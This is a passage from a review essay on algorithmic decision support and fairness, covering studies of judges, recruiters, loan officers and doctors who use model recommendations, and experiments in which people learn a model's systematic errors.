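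Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the law's effect across 142,089 bail decisions by comparing defendants who received a recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. Among defendants with a recommendation, lenient decisions rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, a difference of about 8 points (standard error 3.5). White and Black defendants at low or moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but the rates were about 10 points apart afterwards.

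Judges would otherwise have set money bail in about 68% of these cases. If the law made no judge harsher, then among the cases where judges would have set money bail, they adopted the recommendation for roughly 26% of white defendants and 14% of Black defendants.

If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. Before the law, the difference across all cases was about 1.4 points. Under the mixing benchmark, copying the recommendations at any steady rate would have left a gap between those two figures, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

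Kentucky's judges responded differently to the recommendations by defendant race mostly because judges with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendations for everyone, not only for Black defendants. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the difference between the races shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

In an invented example, one judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants and starts granting lenient bail 20 percentage points more often. Another sees 300 of each and grants it 5 points more often. Neither judge treats the races differently, but lenient bail rises by about 16 points for white defendants overall and by about 9 for Black defendants. Telling each judge to treat defendants alike would barely narrow this gap.

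In Albright's data, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the law. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give Kentucky's elected judges less political protection in racially mixed places if a defendant they release commits a crime. The data fit that theory but don't establish it, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after Albright controlled for whether the county was rural.

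Other work on the same reform supports the distinction between courts and individual judges. According to Albright, Stevenson found in 2018 that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, but that racial disparities did not change once the analysis allowed each court to respond differently over time. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that release before trial rose by only four percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Because judges often departed from the recommendations, courts had plenty of room to differ in how they responded to the reform.

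The statewide difference in overriding is strong evidence because it comes from a sudden change in the law and many cases. It is less certain that the recommendations alone caused the difference, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had used in about 81% of cases beforehand. In a revision under the same title, Albright (2025) lowers the estimated effect of the recommendations on borderline defendants from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and no longer includes the result on race in the abstract.

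Judges in Virginia also overrode sentencing recommendations unequally. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises a study by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny. A recommendation for an alternative such as probation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges disproportionately rejected these recommendations for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative and whose jail terms averaged a month longer. The recommendations had the opposite effect on the gender disparity, reducing judges' usual leniency towards women.

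Ho's figures also show why rejecting a recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. Among offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed and nearly 26% when the judge chose jail. Jail may have made reoffending more likely, or the judges may have known of dangers that the score did not include. If judges had such information more often in Black offenders' cases, it would explain some of the unequal overriding. As in Kentucky, a statewide difference could also come from differences between courts. Withholding the score from judges at random, as researchers have done in one experiment on pretrial decisions, gives a better comparison.

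Stevenson and Doleac also studied Virginia's risk scores and, according to Albright, likewise found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. They also found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Many people would call that mercy, since youth is a traditional reason for a lighter sentence. Responding differently to the same score departs from the tool's advice, and whether that is unjust depends on the reason for it.

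### Why the positive results and the nulls can both be right

The findings conflict less when outcomes across a whole population are considered separately from how each person uses advice. There is good evidence, particularly from Kentucky, that groups can fare differently under the same recommendation, but only limited evidence that an individual gives the same advice more weight for one group. The best experimental support for such individual bias comes from Green and Chen, who found it when scores raised estimated risk but not when scores lowered it for the same participants.

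The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals also found no evidence of selective following. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. The sample was large, but the professionals followed the AI so little that the experiment could not test selective following well. A stronger test would use advice that people usually accept.

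Small differences in how people follow advice for different groups could still matter in a system that handles many cases. The 1.2-point difference in Green and Chen's experiment would change few decisions, but it would lead a court that applies a fixed threshold to thousands of defendants to detain some more Black defendants. The experiments are too small to rule out an effect of that size, and the comparison within Kentucky's courts does not rule it out either.

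None of this added gap is bias transfer, and counting it as such would greatly exaggerate how readily bias passes from a model. In Kentucky, the copying share calculated from the racial gap would be (9.3 − 1.4) ÷ (3.3 − 1.4), or about 4, as if judges had adopted four times the difference between their own gap and that of the recommendations. They followed the recommendations in only about a fifth of the cases where doing so meant changing their decision.

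## How accurate or group-blind predictions can widen a gap

A model whose predictions show no gap between groups can leave the gap in people's own decisions unchanged, and a more accurate model can widen it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an AI that ignored nationality did not reduce the professionals' bias by nationality. This could happen because people use the advice unequally or, more simply, because a prediction that ignores group membership gives them no reason to change their beliefs about the groups.

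### What people learn from a group-blind prediction

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021; revised 2023) turns this idea into a model of belief updating. Suppose the recruiter must estimate each applicant's score on a work test, and the applicants differ on paper only in their sex. Men average 61 and women 59, but the recruiter expects 65 and 55. The recruiter therefore believes the difference is *δ* = 10 points, when it is actually 2.

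The recruiter knows these are guesses. The recruiter's uncertainty about each sex's average follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *τ* = 5 points, and the recruiter treats errors in the two guesses as independent. Individual scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of *σ* = 20. The model has the scores of *n* = 64 past applicants, half of them women, and its prediction is an average of past scores.

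A group-blind model predicts the average of all 64, which should be close to 60. The recruiter already expected 60 for applicants as a whole, so this prediction doesn't change the recruiter's estimates. An unexpected prediction, such as 66, would raise the estimates for men and women by the same amount, because the recruiter was equally unsure about both. Either way, the recruiter still believes the difference is 10 points, since an overall average of 60 fits 65 and 55 as well as 61 and 59.

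A group-aware model predicts the average of the 32 past applicants of the same sex. A recruiter who updates correctly moves each estimate part of the way towards that figure, by the share

*w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*n*)

Here 2*σ*²/*n* is the variance of an average of *n*/2 scores, so the recruiter gives more weight to the model when it has more data. In the example, *w* = 25 ÷ (25 + 12.5), or two-thirds. Subtracting the women's estimate from the men's gives, on average,

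believed difference after advice = (1 − *w*) × *δ* + *w* × true difference

which is 10/3 + 4/3, or about 4.7 points. The next table adds accuracy, measured by the average squared error in estimating an applicant's score, after subtracting the variation between individuals that no group average can predict.

| | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between men and women, model used directly | 0 | 2 |
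| Squared error, model used directly | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Difference between men and women, recruiter with advice | 10 | 4.7 |
| Squared error, recruiter with advice | 18.8 | 7.3 |

An employer who used the predictions directly should prefer the group-blind model, because it treats men and women alike and its predictions are steadier, since each averages 64 scores rather than 32. But if the employer leaves the decision to this recruiter, the group-aware model leads to a smaller gap and a smaller error. Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this is true whenever the person making the decision exaggerates a real difference between the groups.

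The mixing benchmark fails here. A recruiter who copied the group-blind model in two-thirds of cases would cut the difference from 10 points to 3.3, because the model's own difference is zero. The recruiter in the example does give the model a weight of two-thirds, but only in judging how good applicants are overall, so the recruiter's estimates reflect the model's information about the general level but not its equal treatment of men and women. With group-aware advice, the benchmark holds exactly, and the recruiter gives the model a weight of two-thirds on both the general level and the difference between men and women.

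Group-aware advice helps only if several conditions hold. If the recruiter had believed that men and women were equal, the same advice would have created a difference of 1.3 points. If past scores understated women's ability, the recruiter would learn to underestimate it too. A recruiter who simply prefers men has no mistaken belief to correct, and one who is certain of a stereotype will not revise it. Group-blind advice leaves the difference unchanged only if the recruiter is equally unsure about both sexes. A recruiter who was less sure about women would revise the estimate for women more, so a surprisingly high overall average would narrow the difference and a surprisingly low one would widen it.

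"Difference" in this model means unequal estimates for people who are alike on paper, while a gap in true positive rates is a difference between equally qualified people. The two measures can give different results when the groups really differ. But withholding information can also widen gaps under more familiar measures. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Agan and Starr of "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Racial discrimination in callbacks increased, perhaps because employers who could no longer see applicants' records relied on their beliefs about race instead.

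### Guessing maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested their model with 1,241 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on six maths questions, and earned more for accurate guesses. For each test-taker, they saw age, sex and education, along with an average score that stood in for the algorithm. The average covered all test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see averages for both sexes combined or for the test-taker's sex only.

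Women had done better than men overall. Participants who saw mixed averages still guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages guessed no clear difference. This fits the model, since people started with the mistaken belief that men did better, and group-aware advice brought their guesses closer to the truth.

However, Gillis and colleagues warn that the result does not come from participants rating women below men with similar profiles. The researchers chose 12 women and 12 men with matching ages and education. When each profile counted equally, participants with mixed averages rated men and women about the same. The preference for men appeared only when the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had degrees.

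An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose participants guess 70% for anyone with a degree and 50% for anyone without one, and 40% of the women but 60% of the men have degrees. The average guess is then 58% for women and 62% for men, even though participants guess the same for women and men with the same education. The mistake is assuming that a degree predicts the same score for both sexes. In a March 2023 draft, Gillis and colleagues trace much of the women's advantage to educated women, particularly older ones, who did better than educated men.

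The effect of group-aware advice therefore depends on who is compared. The advice removed a difference in favour of men across the test-taking population. Between men and women of the same age and education, it increased the difference in favour of women and brought the guesses closer to the real scores. An employer who wanted equal estimates for equal profiles would see that increase as less fair.

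Participants' preference for men also shrank as the mixed averages became more specific to the test-taker's age and education. If a bias comes from misjudging something other than the group, group-blind information about that other thing can correct part of the bias. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary. Every participant also knew the overall average score from the start, so the results don't show what people would have guessed without help.

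### More precise predictions and a biased evaluator

Making a prediction more accurate for everyone can also widen a gap. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) considers a lender whose software predicts each applicant's risk of default on a scale from 0 to 1. White and minority applicants have the same distribution of true risk. Each prediction equals the true risk plus a random error that favours neither group. A loan officer refuses anyone whose risk seems above 0.5, but adds 0.1 to the predicted risk of minority applicants, and so refuses them when the software predicts a risk above 0.4.

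Write *y* for an applicant's true risk, *s* for the standard deviation of the prediction's error, and Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The difference in the chance of approval between a white and a minority applicant with the same true risk is

Φ((0.5 − *y*) ÷ *s*) − Φ((0.4 − *y*) ÷ *s*)

The table gives the chance of approval, in percent, with a noisy model (*s* = 0.2) and a precise one (*s* = 0.05).

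| True risk | Noisy: white | Noisy: minority | Difference | Precise: white | Precise: minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 84 | 69 | 15 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.60 | 31 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Applicants with a true risk of 0.45 meet the standard for white applicants but fail the stricter one for minorities. With the noisy model, 40% of these minority applicants get a loan because an error pushes their predicted risk below 0.4. Khan calls them "saved by randomness". The precise model makes such errors less often, so the officer's double standard applies almost in full. The precise model shrinks the difference between white and minority applicants whose risk is well away from the two cut-offs, because the officer's penalty seldom changes the outcome there.

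The overall gap can therefore widen or narrow. It equals the share of predictions that fall between the two cut-offs, since the officer treats the groups differently only there. In one of Khan's cases, true risks are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of one-sixth. Many applicants are close to the cut-offs, and switching to the precise model raises the gap in approval rates from about 15 points to 22. If the officer used cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.15 instead, few applicants would be near them, and the same switch would lower the gap from about 8 points to 5. If every level of risk were equally common, the switch would barely change the gap.

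The weakest part of Khan's argument is the assumption that the officer's penalty stays at 0.1. Khan argues that this holds in the short run because officers rarely learn how much the software has improved and get little feedback on their decisions. Over time, though, an officer whose penalty comes from a mistaken belief should reduce it, because a belief about the group adds little to a precise prediction of one person's risk. In the case where the gap rises from 15 points to 22, cutting the penalty by a third, to about 0.067, would cancel the increase. An officer whose penalty comes from dislike of minority applicants has no such reason to reduce it. Khan supports the argument with proofs and simulations, so how often the gap widens in practice is still unknown.

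If the argument is right, it complicates audits. A lender that installs better software and then sees a wider gap may blame the software and retrain it, even though the predictions were equally good for both groups. Limiting the officer's discretion would work better. Khan's follow-up policy paper, *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), argues that a growing disparity after adoption is not enough to identify its cause. The John Deutsch Institute's *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) summarises its advice that organisations should record who overrides recommendations, and why, and compare the pattern across groups. They should also review the surrounding procedures whenever they upgrade a model, because better predictions can expose a bias that noise had hidden.

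The policy paper also warns against telling managers that algorithmic bias is inescapable. According to the John Deutsch Institute, managers who were told this in experiments became more likely to abandon the tool and rely on unguided judgement. In Khan's example, that could be worse than keeping the tool, because the officer's judgement is the source of the gap.

### Who gains when people and models do better together

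Khan, and Gillis and colleagues, both assume a person who is biased against one group. Donahue and colleagues prove without this assumption that if a person and an algorithm together make smaller errors on average than either does alone, at least one type of case must do no better than when the person decides alone.

The proof assumes that, on each type of case, the error of the person with advice lies somewhere between the person's own error and the algorithm's. If every type did better with advice than with the person alone, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type. The combination could then never beat the algorithm, because any weight on the person's judgement would add error. So a combination that beats both overall must leave some type no better off than with the person alone. Where the algorithm is worse than the person, advice makes the type worse off unless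 the person ignores it entirely.

Their example of doctors who grade the severity of a disease shows what this means for inequality. The figures are average errors, in grades.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second type of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor gives the algorithm three-quarters of the weight for the first type of patient and one-quarter for the second. This is sensible, and the combination does better than either alone. It also almost removes the gap between the two types, which was 0.80 for the doctor alone and 0.60 for the algorithm. The smaller gap doesn't show that it comes partly from worse care for the second type, whose average error rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

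Donahue and colleagues also give a condition under which combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's cannot make inequality worse. It concerns the two types of case with the largest and smallest errors after advice. If the person is more accurate than the algorithm on one type and the algorithm is more accurate on the other, the gap between the two types cannot exceed the larger of the gaps that the person and the algorithm had alone. In their earlier example, where the gap grew slightly, the algorithm was more accurate on both. An employer could check the condition with data on the person, the algorithm and the combination, but would need the combined results to identify the two types.

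These types need not be demographic groups. If half the women and half the men in the doctors' example belonged to each type, the average error would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 for both sexes, and comparing women with men would not reveal the loss to the second type. The theorem is a concern for equality between groups mainly when people are especially good at judging one group and the algorithm is especially good at judging the other.

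Other theory points to a conflict between a fair model and fair decisions. As Gillis and colleagues report, Morgan and Pass showed in 2019 that a machine's classifications and the human decisions based on them can both avoid discrimination only in trivial cases. Ge and colleagues later gave similarly strict conditions for preventing a wider gap. These results concern what can be guaranteed, and do not rule out a fair outcome with a particular model and set of users.

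When the model performs better than the person, the two together rarely beat the model alone. In this more usual situation, every group can gain from the model's advice, and fairness depends on how much each group gains.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

The clearest evidence of unequal gains comes from *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024). The study asked doctors from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but eight diseases made up 78% of the images. The main analysis uses the first ten diagnoses from each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who completed the task and passed an attention check.

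For each image, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestion if it differed from them. The doctor could ignore the suggestion, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. Afterwards the doctor learned the correct answer. The researchers did not reveal how accurate the model was.

Working alone, dermatologists gave a correct leading diagnosis five percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care physicians three points less often. Many of these diseases look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients had a larger gap, of seven points when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct.

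The model was almost equally accurate across skin tones, correctly diagnosing the eight main diseases in 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. With its help, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. But among primary-care physicians, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points (*p* = 0.008), to roughly eight. They still improved on dark skin, but at most about half as much as on light skin.

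Doctors adopting the model's suggestions at the same rate on light and dark skin cannot explain this, because the model was slightly better on dark skin and the doctors' gap would have narrowed. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary-care physicians said their training on darker skin had been insufficient, compared with one-third of the dermatologists.

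A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still be more useful for one of them, which is another possible explanation for the wider gap. If the model's correct answers on dark skin were more often ones that doctors had already reached, its suggestions could correct fewer of their mistakes there. The gap would then grow even if doctors responded to useful suggestions in the same way on all skin tones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing, for each skin tone, how often doctors who were initially wrong accepted a correct suggestion.

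Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists, but how much they differed from primary-care physicians is uncertain. That difference was significant when a correct diagnosis could appear anywhere on the doctor's list (eight points, *p* = 0.034), but not for the leading diagnosis alone (four points, *p* = 0.227). The researchers also chose the eight diseases partly because dermatologists expected to find differences by skin tone in them, so the size of the gaps may be unusual.

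The experiment also tested whether doctors follow a more accurate model more often. Half the doctors received suggestions from a version that the researchers had artificially improved by correcting 65% of the original model's mistakes. This raised its accuracy across all the images from 47% to 84%. On the 236 images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list in 47% of cases with the better version and 40% with the original. Primary-care physicians did so in 61% and 54% of cases. Since the suggestions were identical, the difference probably comes from what doctors had learned about the model on other images.

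This is direct evidence that greater accuracy can make people respond more to a model's recommendations, which would also carry more of a biased model's gap into their decisions. The increase was modest, however, as a 37-point improvement in accuracy made doctors change their list only seven points more often.

When the researchers moved the button for adopting the suggestion as the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, doctors used it less, and the accuracy of their leading diagnosis fell by 12 points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care physicians. Moving the button had no significant effect on the gap between skin tones.

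### Chest pain and a result with no added bias

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found that physicians gained equally from GPT-4's help whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The script was always the same, but half the physicians saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For two questions they all read the same prepared response, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

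| Correct answers | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% |
| After advice | 65% | 80% |
| Reported gain, in points | 18 | 18 |

Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. The difference between the two gains was far from significant (*p* = 0.88), but with only 25 physicians for each patient, the trial could easily have missed a five-point widening of the gap like the one among Groh's primary-care physicians.

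It is harder to explain why the physicians were initially more accurate for the Black woman (*p* < 0.01), since an earlier experiment with the same videos had found bias in the other direction. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. They had not told the physicians that the patient's race and sex were part of the study, but some may have guessed. The two videos also differ in race, sex and actor, so nobody can tell which of these caused the gap.

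Because the gains were nearly equal, the advice did not remove the gap either. After using GPT-4, physicians still scored about 15 percentage points higher for the Black woman than for the white man. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain was larger for the Black woman, at 17 of 37 points (nearly half), than for the white man, at 18 of 53 (about a third). By that measure, the advice did more for the patient who was already better served, although the sample is too small to give this difference much weight.

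The largest gains came on the first question, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. Only 12% of physicians initially got it right, and one prepared response, the same for every patient, corrected much of this error. Such advice may be less likely to widen a gap than a model's suggestion about a photograph, because a physician can check it against clinical guidelines that apply equally to both patients. A generalist who doubts a suggested diagnosis on dark skin has much less to check it against.

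The trial used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers confirmed at the time that its recommendations did not change with the patient's stated race or sex. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, newer versions sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, concludes that AI's role in reducing physicians' bias remains uncertain.

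## Systematic errors that people learn and keep

In the chest-pain trial, as in most experiments so far, the researchers measured what people decided while they could see the advice. But people who see many recommendations may also learn from them, which could affect how they judge cases where they get no advice. This influence is called carry-over if it continues after the advice stops.

Learning could make a biased error spread further than random errors of the same size. Suppose one model scores every applicant with a career break 25 points too low, while another is off by about 25 points on average, in no particular direction. A recruiter could learn from the first model to mark down career breaks and keep doing so without the model. The second model's errors have no pattern to learn, and they tend to cancel out. If they have a standard deviation of 30 points, their average over 30 applicants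 with career breaks will typically be within 5 or 6 points of zero (30 ÷ √30 ≈ 5.5), while the first model's scores will still be 25 points too low on average.

Most experiments on this question concern systematic errors about tissue samples, faces or moving dots, not gaps between social groups. They can show that people learn a pattern of errors, but not that people would learn one about women or ethnic minorities as readily, since few people have prejudices about tissue samples or would think a rule about them unfair.

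### A diagnosis task with one kind of error

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease. Each "tissue sample" was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI labelled the samples positive or negative. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and labelled all the others correctly. In the first two experiments, it made ten errors in 60 samples. Participants practised beforehand but got no feedback during the task.

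In the first experiment, 85 students who used the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for the 84 students who worked without it. In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online also judged 25 additional samples, all without the AI. Those who had used the AI earlier still misclassified 18% of the misleading ones, compared with 5% for those who had never used it.

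In the third experiment, half of the 197 participants worked through 40 samples with the AI and then 40 alone, and the rest did the reverse. People who started with the AI got 37% of the misleading samples wrong with it and 33% wrong afterwards. People who started alone got 7% wrong, but 37% once they had the AI, so practising alone first did not protect them.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the carry-over. People may have learned the AI's error, or they may have stopped looking closely at the samples and been slow to start again. Their data favour learning. Inattention should also have caused mistakes on the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells, but people who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of those wrong afterwards. They seem instead to have moved the line between positive and negative. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells have no correct answer,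 but people who had used the AI tended to put them in the category that it had wrongly given to the misleading samples. In the third experiment they did so 74% of the time, against 53% for people who had not yet seen the AI.

In the second experiment, 58% of the participants with the AI reported errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. Noticing some errors is easier than working out that they all concern one kind of sample, and a person who had adopted the AI's rule would not recognise them as errors.

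### What medical students learned

The same task produced similar results with 86 medical students. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) let half of the students use the AI for the first 60 samples, then had all of them judge 25 more without it. The table compares errors on the misleading samples across the experiments that included a later phase without AI.

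| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI | People with no AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

The study also tested whether students learned from the AI's correct advice. On the other samples with a right answer, students who had used the AI made almost no errors afterwards, while the control group got about 2% wrong (p = 0.012). Over the 20 later samples with a right answer, using the AI therefore added about 1.25 errors per student on the kind of sample the AI had got wrong and prevented about 0.3 on the others.

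This does not mean that people learn bad advice more readily than good. The control group was so accurate that correct advice had almost nothing to improve. Good advice removed nearly all of the few remaining errors, while bad advice caused only about a quarter of the errors it could have. No group had a fully accurate AI, or one whose ten errors were scattered at random. Accuracy can carry over when people have more to learn. Vicente and colleagues cite research on the board game Go, in which players' own decisions improved after AI programs that could beat them appeared.

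The experiments do not show how long the learned errors last, because the phase without AI always came immediately after the phase with it. In the second experiment, the errors roughly halved as soon as the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute's statement that biased advice can influence people "in the long term" goes beyond this evidence, and the later paper recommends that future studies leave a gap between the two phases.

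### Faces and an exaggerated bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied an error that began with people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

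The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent and right only 63% of the time. When a model cannot predict an answer from the image, its best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on other labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the model's bias was also 3%. When the labels were random and 53% were "more sad", the model answered "more sad" every time.

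A new group of 50 people judged 150 groups of faces alone and then 300 with the model. In the trials with the model, they answered, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of cases where the model disagreed with them and almost never where it agreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also changed. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time alone and 61.4% of the time in the last 50 trials with the model. This rise was about three-quarters of the gap between their starting rate and the model's rate. Nobody told them the correct answers, so people who thought the model was well trained had some reason to conclude that sad groups were more common. Glickman and Sharot describe such learning as arguably rational.

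To test whether it mattered that the adviser was an AI, the researchers repeated the experiment with answers from other people, and in two further groups they misdescribed where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when contradicted | Average rise in "more sad" first answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Model | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
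| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 |

Believing the adviser was human roughly halved how often people switched to the model's answers. The effect of this belief on what they learned is less certain, since it appeared only as slower growth in bias over time (p = 0.026). The Dutch participants who judged teachers followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human's, but their human adviser was an expert. In this study, the supposed human adviser was another participant, whom people had little reason to trust.

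Glickman and Sharot conclude from the bottom row that interaction between humans does not amplify bias. But the human advisers answered "more sad" only 55% of the time, so there was much less bias to learn. If people had adopted the same share of the advisers' bias as they did of the model's, their own answers would have shifted by less than two points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

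### Accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments comes closest to directly comparing how bias and accuracy pass to people. In each trial, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. The noisy one was wrong by about the same amount, but in either direction.

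Participants gave their own estimate on each trial before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it, and any change in their estimates had to come from earlier trials. In the table, bias is the average amount by which estimates were too high, and error is the average distance from the correct answer in either direction, both in percentage points.

| | Algorithm's bias | Algorithm's error | People's bias | People's error |
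|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With accurate algorithm | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With noisy algorithm | about 0 | 25.33 | 1.15 | 14.36 |
| With biased algorithm | 24.96 | 24.96 | 2.66 | 14.73 |

The noisy algorithm was unbiased but as inaccurate as the biased one, so comparing the two separates the effect of bias from that of accuracy. People's estimates were 1.51 points higher with the biased algorithm than with the noisy one (p = 0.006), which is about 6% of the difference between the algorithms' biases (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 10%). To measure the effect of accuracy, we can compare the noisy and accurate algorithms, which were both unbiased. People's error was 0.88 points lower with the accurate one (p = 0.01), or about 3.5% of the difference between the algorithms' errors (interval roughly 1% to 6%).

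These figures support the claim that people learn a systematic error more than random errors of the same size. They are only weak evidence that bias passes to people at a higher rate than accuracy does, because the two intervals overlap heavily. Both rates are low because people had only 30 trials with each algorithm.

In follow-up experiments, separate groups of 50 people used only the biased algorithm or only the accurate one for 150 trials. The biased algorithm raised people's estimates by 5.0 points on average, a fifth of its bias. The accurate one reduced people's error by 3.6 points. That would be nearly a quarter of their initial error if it was about 15 points, as in the main experiment. Both effects grew with practice, and neither seems clearly stronger.

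Glickman and Sharot report that the biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. Their tests cannot establish this. In one, they divided each person's change in bias by that person's bias when working alone. This ratio is unstable because many people's bias must have been close to zero. In the other, they converted each person's three changes in bias, one per algorithm, into standard scores, and did the same for accuracy. This removes the size of the changes, so someone whose bias rose by 1, 1 and 4 points with the three algorithms would get the same scores as someone whose bias rose by 10, 10 and 40. They found no difference between bias and accuracy on this test, but it compares only how consistently each algorithm stood out from the others.

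The table also shows how an employer could overlook a learned bias, since people were no less accurate with the biased algorithm than when they worked alone. When individual estimates miss by 15 points on average, a steady two-point shift adds only about a tenth of a point to the average error. The participants did not notice much either. On a seven-point scale, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence on them about one point higher than the biased one's, and they did not rate the biased one's influence significantly higher than the noisy one's.

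### A model that overdiagnosed a rare disease

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues on colds, influenza and dengue fever offers some independent support for this kind of learning. The skewed model leaned towards dengue, the most common disease in its training data, although participants had read that dengue is very rare in Europe. The researchers tested whether the model would encourage base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

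All participants used both models, and for each model the researchers chose 30 cases it got right and 30 it got wrong. Advice from the balanced model cut the odds of people diagnosing dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. Over time, people also diagnosed dengue more often before seeing the advice on a case when they used the skewed model, and less often when they used the balanced one.

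This happened even though people accepted the skewed model's answer only 12% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, compared with 55% for the balanced model. People can evidently pick up a model's general tendency while rejecting most of its individual recommendations.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis of change over time was exploratory and the set of cases for the skewed model contained more dengue. Participants who came to expect dengue may have correctly learned how common it was among the patients they saw, however common it is in Europe.

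Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that researchers in this field rarely preregister their experiments and that fewer than a tenth of the papers Collins had read share their data. The work on learned errors is better in both respects. Vicente and Matute preregistered their second and third experiments, von Felten and colleagues preregistered their main tests, and Glickman and Sharot published their data. Little of this work has been replicated, however. The tissue-sample experiments come from one overlapping group of researchers, and their results vary. In a later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants who received no information about the AI's accuracy again repeated its errors afterwards, but they divided the ambiguous samples almost evenly. No independent team appears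 to have repeated the comparison of accurate, biased and noisy algorithms.

### From learned errors to gaps between groups

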